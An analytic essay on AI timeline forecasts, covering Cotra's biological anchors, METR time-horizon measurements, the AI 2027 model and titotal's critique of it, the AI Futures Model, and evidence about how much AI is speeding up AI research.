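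Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, came closest. He expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra had assumed, though he had two more years of data. He also thought the model understated the uncertainty because it used single values for the rates at which chip prices fell and algorithms improved.

That second criticism explains why the model gave so little probability to early dates. Cotra spread the compute requirement over many orders of magnitude but used narrow assumptions about growth, so TAI could arrive early only if training needed little compute. If she had instead given equal chances to algorithmic progress of 1.3x, 1.7x and 3x a year, the gap would have had a one in three chance of closing in 13 years, even with the requirement fixed at twelve orders of magnitude. A formal sensitivity analysis over such a range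 would also have shown that algorithmic progress deserved more research. Cotra did discuss which inputs mattered most and let readers change them, but readers had no way of knowing which changes were realistic.

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the method itself. His 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, compares it with earlier attempts to predict AI from the brain's computing power, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec's. He didn't trust the anchors, and he argued that if current methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then, making the calculation irrelevant. He therefore expected TAI sooner than Cotra did, either because deep learning worked quickly or because something replaced it.

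Alexander thinks this either-or argument was basically right, since deep learning did produce results quickly, although the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected has yet to appear. He considers the reasoning models of 2024, which use extra computation while answering, too small a change to count as a new paradigm, but that is debatable. GPT-5 probably used only two or three times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times as much as the one before. Much recent progress has therefore come from something other than larger training runs, and Cotra's model did not include that source of progress separately. A defender could count it as algorithmic progress, but if any improvement can count as algorithmic progress, no discovery could show that the model's structure was wrong.

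### One wrong number or a sound structure?

The constant-rate calculation supports the view that one number ruined the forecast, because correcting only the estimate of algorithmic progress brings the date close to the one obtained by using all the measured figures. Alexander sees this as good news for forecasting, since Cotra's basic picture, in which AI improves fairly smoothly as effective compute grows, has held up well, and she stated her inputs separately, so other people could find the faulty one and replace it. If she had given only a verbal argument for the 2050s, the error would have been much harder to identify.

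Cotra also did better than some respected forecasters on one important input, the cost of the most expensive training run. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her assumptions with those of superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Their median forecast for the most expensive run by 2024 was $35 million, while Cotra's figure for 2025 was $1 billion. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, probably cost about $400 million to train. Replacing all of Cotra's judgments with the superforecasters' would have made this part of the model worse.

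Still, it is too early to say that the correction worked. Researchers have checked the growth rates, but they can't yet check the forecast date for TAI. Alexander's evidence for the corrected date is that 2030 "matches the current vibes", but many of the people who expect that date extend the same trends. In spring 2026, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still gave 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives this century.

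The corrected number may not be final either. Epoch AI finds that software for the first stage of training improves several-fold each year but considers the subject poorly understood. The usual estimate of 3x a year comes from data that end in 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds that for models from 2023 to 2025, the compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. With physical compute growing 3.6x a year, those rates would close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in five to seven years. Matching an old result may be easier than reaching a new one, so this could be the wrong rate for the model, as the AlexNet figure was.

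Physical compute may also grow more slowly. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. Training runs can grow faster than that only for a while, by using a larger share of the chips or running for longer. If they grew only as fast as chip sales, with algorithms still improving 3x a year, the twelve orders of magnitude would take 13.7 years instead of 11.7.

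In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, had agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for setting rough limits. This seems the best way to use it. The model's structure made it reasonable in 2020 to take TAI this century seriously, and researchers could see from it which quantities to measure. It could not support a median of 2052 when a plausible change to one input would move the date by eight years, and the same applies to the corrected date of 2030.

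## Can past data show which growth curve to use? The dispute over AI 2027's timeline model

Cotra had to estimate how much computing power a transformative model would need, and nobody could check the figure. The timeline model behind *AI 2027* starts from the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, which is easier to observe. Its forecasters still had to decide how that length would grow, and curves that fit past data about equally well can give dates several years apart.

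### How METR measures time horizons

METR introduced the time horizon measurement in March 2025. An AI's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it is as likely to succeed as to fail. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a human, and the AI usually takes much less time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt tasks from those fields, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR uses the scores to fit a curve for that AI:

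ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log2(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the length of the task. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. p is 50% when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). This horizon is an average over very uneven results. Among tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

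METR then plots the horizons against release dates on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means a constant doubling time. In the original study, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The first five values in this table come from *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the last from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

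| AI system | Released | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | by September 2026 | about a work week |

These numbers are uncertain because they change when METR revises its tasks or statistical methods. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added and removed tasks, switched testing software and re-estimated 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose from the original estimate of 2 hours 17 minutes, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. About five weeks later, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

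METR (2026) puts the usual error in its measurements at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had few tasks left that could show its limits. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Long tasks are scarce partly because paying people to do them is expensive. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counted only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range that mattered most for 2025 models.

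The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR had no usable human times for 29% of them and relied on an expert's estimate. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample, and that the tasks differ from real work because mistakes seldom have consequences and cooperation is seldom required. METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that horizons vary greatly between fields. They were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual tasks on a computer.

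Most of these problems affect the height of the line more than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. A systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The slope could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers, because the long tasks would then be harder than their recorded times suggest. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check this.

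When horizons double every four months, misestimating today's horizon by a factor of two moves a forecast by only four months, whereas changing the assumed shape of future growth can move it by years.

### AI 2027's two methods

Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's timeline model, published in April 2025, forecasts when a *superhuman coder* will arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's coding work about 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Its simpler method extrapolates the growth of METR's 80% time horizon to the length at which the forecaster expects such an AI. Jurkovic set that length at 1.5 months of work, while Lifland set it at ten years to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and real ones.

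Both started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months (80% interval 2.5 to 9 months). They gave about 40% probability to exponential growth and about 40% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Each run of the program draws the uncertain inputs at random and adds a few months for the AI to become cheap enough.

The program then shortens the wait to account for AI's help with research. In a typical run, algorithmic progress starts at about 1.1 times its 2024 speed, and this multiplier rises as the superhuman coder gets closer. The program averages the multiplier with a fixed value of one for compute. A simulated day with an average of 1.5 counts as a day and a half of progress.

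Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best human score on RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks. The time horizon then grows until AI can handle well-specified projects of about 100 hours. After that, the forecasters directly estimate how long it will take to cross several remaining gaps, such as coping with large and complicated codebases. At their central values, the growth in time horizon takes about 18 months and crossing the remaining gaps takes 24.5. This method also uses the speed-up adjustment.

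### A curve with a built-in deadline

Suppose the first doubling takes a time T and each later doubling takes a fraction *a* less than the one before. Then n doublings take:

T + T(1−a) + T(1−a)² + … + T(1−a)^(n−1) = T(1 − (1−a)^n) / a

As n increases, (1−a)^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds T/a. With T = 4.5 months and *a* = 0.1, any number of doublings fits into 45 months. Solving for the horizon H after t months, from a starting value H0, gives:

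H = H0 × (1 − at/T)^(ln 2 / ln(1−a))

With these inputs, H = 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.6), which becomes infinite at 45 months and has no meaning after that. The feedback equation for software progress produces the same curve when p is about 1.15.

The table shows how many months the curve takes to rise from 15 minutes to each forecaster's threshold, before any adjustment for AI's help with research. A month of work is 167 hours.

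| Shortening per doubling (*a*) | To 1.5 months of work | To 10 years of work | Latest possible date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% (exponential) | 45 | 73 | none |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times Jurkovic's. Under exponential growth it takes 28 months longer to reach, but with *a* at 10% it takes only eight months longer.

### titotal's critique

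In June 2025 titotal, a computational physicist, reviewed the model's code and published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. titotal mainly criticized the superexponential curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had fixed *a* at 10% in every run, although it was one of the most influential inputs. They had also given the starting horizon no uncertainty.

A Reddit user had changed the model's starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds and found that the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. A start 60 billion times lower needs almost 36 more doublings, which would add more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. On the superexponential curve, they add about 15 months to Jurkovic's 29. The change therefore had little effect on the superexponential runs, which produced the early peak, but the simulation's median moved to 2035 because more than half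 of the runs used other curves.

titotal found little support for the curve in the accompanying text. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less extra skill than going from one day to two. A fixed 10% reduction implies that the later step is about 60% as hard. titotal thought the opposite more likely for language models, which learn from examples, because the internet has far more tutorials for short projects than for long ones. Neither side had measured it.

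The forecasters also argued that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them, but titotal pointed out that this makes progress look faster than it is. If older models were released seven months after training and newer ones after one month, the improvements were further apart than the release dates. The forecasters had also cited the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, but many kinds of curve bend upwards, and this trend might have been a temporary jump. Finally, they argued that a superhuman AI should be able to complete tasks of any length. They had doubts about this argument themselves, since METR's method gives an infinite horizon only if the success rate stops falling as tasks get longer.

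When titotal ran the speed-up adjustment backwards, it implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic estimated in the same document that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%. To match both the present multiplier of 1.1 and no speed-up in 2022, the equation would need a multiplier of only 1.17 when the superhuman coder arrives, which is hardly any acceleration. The adjustment also meant that the runs labelled exponential were superexponential. In the runs labelled superexponential, it accelerated a curve that was already accelerating, and with the forecasters' central inputs the result was far from METR's historical data.

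titotal mostly examined those central inputs and not the full range of random draws, so some simulated curves would have fitted better. Still, when a model's central curve misses most of the data behind it, its forecasters owe readers an explanation. They might have argued that the trend changed in 2024 and that earlier points no longer mattered, but then they would have had only about a year of data from which to judge the shape.

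The text and code of the preferred method did not match either. The text described an S-shaped curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, with an assumed ceiling of 2.0. On this curve, AI would probably match the best human score between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation did not use this result, because Lifland had entered his own range of September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic had entered August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland said the fit had informed their estimates. titotal first wrote that the document omitted these inputs, then found them in a table and apologised, but still argued that readers would think the simulation used the fitted curve.

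When titotal fitted the ceiling as well, the curve levelled off almost at once, below the score the method requires. titotal didn't believe that result, but used it to show that early data from an S-curve cannot determine where the curve will level off. In another inconsistency, Lifland and Jurkovic assumed three-month doublings for the engineering complexity gap, but their superexponential curve would have reached doublings of little more than a month by that stage.

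The graph that the AI Futures Project had shared widely did not come from the model. According to its caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the code used 10%. The graph showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have made the fit look worse. But members of the group had compared new AI systems with this graph and counted the agreement as weak support for their forecast.

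### What Lifland conceded and what he defended

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication and accepted several points. He agreed to drop the argument about release delays and to explain where the RE-Bench dates came from. He also plotted simulated runs in which the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, as in the story, and concluded that the public graph did not represent those runs.

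In a reply on LessWrong, Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal with a $500 bounty but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They agreed that more of the model should rest on data, but thought this was not yet feasible for every important factor. They also defended adjusting a statistical fit by judgment, as they had done for RE-Bench. This is reasonable if forecasters clearly disclose it, because they may know things that six or seven benchmark scores don't capture.

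The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* (2025), praised the work behind the critique but thought that titotal in several places demanded too close a match with past data. He added that most other claims about the future of AI would fail much faster under the same scrutiny, and that nobody had produced a better forecast. These points are a fair defence of the attempt, but they don't justify choosing a 10% reduction over 5% or zero.

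Lifland had already revised the model by the time the critique appeared. The new version treated *a* as uncertain and calculated AI's help with research in much more detail. It moved his dates about two years later, with a median of 2030 for his preferred method. It also raised the chance that the horizon would eventually grow superexponentially to roughly 90%, though in many runs this growth began only after the horizon had passed a randomly chosen length. titotal found a delayed start even harder to justify, because a recent upturn in the data is no evidence for a change that hasn't begun. The group replaced this model with a larger one at the end of 2025.

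### Curves that agree about the past

titotal also fitted two different accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points. Each had three adjustable numbers, and on a graph they were almost indistinguishable up to 2025. One was AI 2027's type of curve, with *a* at 8.4%, and it reached an infinite horizon before 2030. The other accelerated more gently and gave a horizon of a few months at the same date.

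Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, compared growth curves more formally, using METR's later data. Moss fitted one statistical model to all the tasks and AI systems together, and let ability follow one of four curves over time. All four fit the data about equally well. The table gives each curve's average dates for reaching 50% horizons of one month and 125 years. The 125-year horizon matters in the AI Futures Project's later model.

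| Growth of the time horizon | One month | 125 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Accelerating (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that, like AI 2027's, becomes infinite on a definite date. METR's data hardly changed the estimate of that date from whatever Moss had assumed at the start, so someone who believes in such a curve can keep almost any date for it without contradicting the data. Within the power-law family, the data did count against growth slower than exponential.

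In the same post, Moss argued that METR had overstated what AI can do at 80% success by about a factor of ten, because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. METR's researchers disagreed, and one of its statisticians had built a similar model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, perhaps because he treated tasks with only estimated human times separately. In Moss's own results, switching to the lower estimate delays a one-month horizon by 11 to 20 months. Even a tenfold difference in estimates of present ability therefore matters less than the choice of curve, which moves the date of a 125-year horizon by up to two and a half years, not counting curves that level off.

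METR prefers the exponential because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which also goes to infinity, and because METR saw no slowdown that would justify an S-curve. METR reported that its exponential, which is a straight line on a logarithmic graph, explained 98% of the variation. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) disputes METR's choice, fitting an S-curve to the same measurements and putting the point of fastest growth in the past. A good fit to early data is weak evidence about later growth, whichever curve is used.

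A third possibility is a bend between two straight lines. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated doubling times of about 210 days over the longer run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These estimates could reflect a smooth acceleration or a switch to a faster exponential. *METR Time Horizons* favours a switch, and attributes the rise in growth from about 3x a year before 2024 to about 10x a year to companies' rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training took up a large share of spending and could no longer grow so much faster than total spending.

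Some doublings in task length may also add more difficulty than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that every doubling adds the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore added much less difficulty than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in length. Outside that range, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling.

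Lifland and Jurkovic argue that doublings get easier as tasks get longer. The data do show some easier doublings, but only for tasks shorter than about half an hour. Up to the longest tasks in the data, about 30 hours, there is no sign that each doubling is 10% easier than the last. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship could flatten or steepen beyond that point. AI 2027's curve could still be right about tasks of a month or a year, but only if the pattern changes in a way nobody has yet observed.

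### Testing the curves against 2026

titotal ended the critique with six curves that someone could defend with a plausible story, and gave the date at which each one reaches the two thresholds for a superhuman coder:

| Curve | 1.5 months of work | 10 years of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superexponential, doublings shorten by 20% | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential with speed-ups, Jurkovic's central inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
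| Exponential at the 2024–25 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gentle acceleration | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levels off at ten hours | never | never |

The fastest two have failed. In spring 2026 the best 80% horizon METR had measured was 3.1 hours, for the Mythos preview, far short of the 250 hours in 1.5 months of work. Even at 50% success, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is only about a week. The public graph also rose too fast. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, and a commenter noted that the graph showed four hours for the end of 2025. METR later put the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at that time, at about 42 minutes.

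Time horizons have grown faster than METR's long-run exponential. If the horizon had doubled every seven months from 15 minutes in February 2025, it would have reached one hour by April 2026, a third of what METR measured. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Cotra, who now works at METR, says she forecast in January 2026 that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year. That was already more than the older trend implied, but within weeks she thought it was much too low. Lifland and Jurkovic did better on this point than their critic, who had warned against assuming the recent pace would last. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months from 3.1 hours, it will reach Jurkovic's threshold in early 2028 and Lifland's in early 2030. These dates fall between the ones given by the third and fourth curves in the table.

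The November 2026 update also counts against an early levelling-off. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's newest results, and Faisal reports that the exponential trend has not broken. An S-curve whose fastest growth came before 2026 does not fit this trend well. Growth could still level off at a higher point, as it could after any exponential trend.

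It is much harder to tell whether growth is exponential or superexponential. Every curve in the next table starts at 15 minutes in February 2025 and omits AI 2027's speed-up adjustment.

| 80% time horizon | Exponential, 4.5-month doublings | Exponential, 3.6-month doublings | Superexponential, 4.5 months and 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2026 | 2.2 hours | 3.7 hours | 2.9 hours |
| September 2026 | 4.7 hours | 9.7 hours | 9.2 hours |
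| August 2027 | 25 hours | 81 hours | 340 hours |
| February 2028 | 64 hours | 256 hours | 9,900 hours |

The measured 3.1 hours fits all three curves within METR's error. A slightly faster exponential stays close to the superexponential curve throughout 2026, and the two differ by a factor of four only around August 2027. The doubling times weakly favour the exponential. On AI 2027's curve they should have fallen from 4.5 months to about 2.6 by September 2026, but METR's latest figure is 3.6. This comparison is inconclusive because METR's figure averages over a longer period and uses different tasks.

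### Evidence about causes

Because the curves fit equally well, forecasters have reason to look at what drives the growth. titotal noted that the most obvious cause of superexponential growth is AI's help with AI research, which AI 2027 handled separately. In November 2026 METR published an estimate of that effect at Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI.

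This is better evidence for acceleration than another curve fit, but outsiders cannot check much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR also thinks the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the change. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and cites economists who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. Also, a single doubling of speed would only move growth from one exponential to a steeper one. Growth would be superexponential only if the better models kept raising the speed.

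Data from real work show much lower ability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to each month's two rates gives a 50% horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, far below a work week. The implied doubling time is about five months, although two data points per month allow only a crude estimate, and researchers may hand over harder tasks as the agents improve. Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, and finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than METR's trend predicts.

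METR's newest tasks suggest one reason for the difference. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train AI more easily on tasks that a program can check, and METR's time-horizon tasks are of that kind. A superhuman coder would also have to choose what to build and recognise when a result is worthless, so even a perfectly extrapolated horizon might give the wrong date for its arrival.

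More measurements may not show which curve is right in time. The two closest curves separate in 2027, when they give horizons of about 80 and 340 hours. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat* expects that METR may soon be unable to tell whether a horizon exceeds 200 hours, because collecting human times for such long tasks costs too much. Jurkovic's threshold of 250 hours and Lifland's of 20,000 are both above that limit. METR might still detect the effects of systems with horizons that long in other ways, such as measuring how much they speed up research.

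## Do larger models and better evidence make the forecasts steadier?

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced the timeline model behind *AI 2027* with a much larger one, the AI Futures Model. The group revised its forecasts three times in 2026, each time to earlier dates. Some of the shift came from better evidence, mainly a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The rest came from changes to the model and to the forecasters' judgments about its inputs.

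### Three stages and 33 parameters

The AI Futures Model simulates a feedback loop. Researchers and AI systems develop better software, which raises effective compute. Higher effective compute makes AI more capable, so it does a larger share of the research.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. By default the curve has a ceiling of 105%, so AI can do all coding at some finite level of ability. Until then, the tasks AI can't do slow coding overall, because extra work on one task barely makes up for neglecting another. The parameters that Thomas Kwa lists in his note for METR imply an elasticity of substitution of about one-third between coding tasks and about 0.87 between research labour and compute. The second figure is just low enough that a shortage of either labour or compute would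 eventually limit progress. The stage ends with Automated Coder (AC), the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools.

In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. With better taste, researchers make more progress on the same computers. This stage ends at the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone, when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

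In the third stage, automated researchers improve their successors. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, as in the simple feedback equation. The simulation continues to superintelligence, past Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The much larger model's 33 parameters let forecasters disagree about one part of the process without rebuilding everything else. But the original version's forecast still depended heavily on the shape of the growth curve, the same issue that was disputed in *AI 2027*. Kwa found that changing one parameter, which measures how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, could move AC from 2028 to 2049.

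### Kwa's eight-parameter version

Kwa had found the AI Futures Model very complex when he summarised it, so in February 2026 he published a smaller relative with two equations:

S′(t) = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f(t) = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

The first equation gives how fast software efficiency, S, improves. L is the number of human researchers, C is compute and f is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when f is 50%, each of those tasks gets twice as many people, and when f is 99%, each gets 100 times as many. The exponents α and ζ measure how much extra labour and compute help, and β measures how much harder further improvements become.

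The second equation gives the fraction of tasks that AI can do. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, v is how quickly automation rises after that, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, so automation approaches 100% but never reaches it.

| Input | Kwa's assumption |
| --- | --- |
| Share of AI research automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
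| Growth in effective compute that takes automation from 50% to 73% | 4.5-fold to 67-fold |
| Labour's share of the returns, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Total returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Difficulty exponent, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Initial growth of software efficiency | 5x a year |
| Growth of compute | 2.6x a year until 2029, then slower |
| Growth of human labour | Doubles yearly until 2029, then 10% a year |

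A rough calculation shows where the dates come from. With the first two inputs at the middle of their ranges (on a log scale for the second), raising automation from 37.5% to 99% takes about two million times as much effective compute. At the initial rates, effective compute grows 13-fold a year, so this would take 5.7 years and end in 2031. The fastest automation in Kwa's range gives the start of 2029, and the slowest gives 2034. In the full simulation, automation brings the date forward by speeding up software progress, while diminishing returns and slower growth in compute delay it. The simulation's median date for 99% automation is late 2032, or mid-2032 according to another passage of the same note.

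Even with β at 0.9, the median was only 2034. Slow automation pushed it to 2036 only when going from 50% to 73% automation required more than a 37-fold increase in effective compute.

Most of Kwa's simplifications delay automation. He rules out full automation, superexponential growth in time horizons and any substitution between tasks. Setting the elasticity between labour and compute at exactly 1 has the opposite effect. Lifland told him that the larger model doesn't set it at 1 because infinite compute would then produce infinite progress even with a fixed amount of labour. Kwa found that less implausible than Lifland did, and noted that the ratio of labour to compute changes too little in the relevant years for the choice to matter much.

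Arguably, Kwa's model is implausibly confident. He concluded that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it down. Much of the disagreement among forecasters is about how likely a stall is, and the model allows almost no chance of one, because it fixes the growth of compute and human labour and treats values outside its ranges for the other inputs as impossible. By contrast, Lifland's August 2026 forecast left a 10% chance that AC, which requires only coding, would arrive after October 2070. Kwa built the model in about 15 hours from educated guesses and doesn't put much weight on its exact dates. He wanted to test it on past data, but AI did too little research before 2025 to make that possible.

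### From time horizons to uplift

The AI Futures Project had its own doubts about time horizons. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. They turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI is no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus one:

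months to AC = doubling time × log2((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a 2x uplift today, a doubling time of five months and a 20x uplift at AC. With these inputs, reaching AC takes 5 × log2(19), or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

| Changed input | Arrival of AC |
| --- | --- |
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 1.2x | May 2029 |
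| Uplift today is 4x | September 2027 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 7 months | February 2029 |
| Uplift at AC is 10x | December 2027 |
| Uplift at AC is 32x | September 2028 |

These shifts are much smaller than the 21-year shift that one time-horizon parameter could produce. The choice of finishing threshold matters least, which is the main reason the forecasters prefer uplift. They also expect uplift's growth to stay closer to exponential, so the dispute about superexponential curves matters less.

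However, uplift is much harder to measure than a time horizon. In a randomised trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% (an uplift of 1.22x) for developers from its earlier study and by 4% (1.04x) for new recruits. The intervals around both estimates included zero effect. METR thought the true effects could be much larger, because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a trial in which they might have to work without it. Kokotajlo treated 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

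At the other extreme, Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4x in April 2026. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true gain nearer 1.6x. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and Kwa (2026) inferred from this an uplift of more than 2x, but some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, but AI can easily produce longer code for the same result.

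The doubling time is uncertain too. In Anthropic's surveys, reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the Mythos preview model was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and Kokotajlo then chose five months out of respect for colleagues who expected slower growth. Constant exaggeration by staff would distort the trend in uplift less than its level, but staff may exaggerate more as the tools become more impressive.

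A broader survey by METR (2026) gives slower growth. Participants estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 in March 2027. The past estimates imply a doubling time of about seven months, but the forecast implies 20 months. Using 20 months in the uplift formula would delay AC until late 2033. These figures measure value rather than speed, so they can't directly replace Kokotajlo's, but they do show that the simple model is still sensitive to an input that people estimate very differently.

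In the full AI Futures Model, today's uplift and its growth rate now determine how much effective compute is needed to reach AC. The forecasters also tried using company revenue instead of uplift. Revenue at the leading AI company had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score, and they guessed what revenue a company would have when AC arrived. Each forecaster then chose weights for uplift, revenue and time horizons. Revenue is easy to observe, but it depends on more than capability, including the share of compute a company uses to serve customers.

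### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's November study came closer to measuring the loop directly. For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and records of AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. The data covered unreleased models as well.

Their conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025 rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since that month (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall range was wider, at 1.3 to 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The choice of analysis therefore affects the estimate at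 least as much as statistical error within any one analysis.

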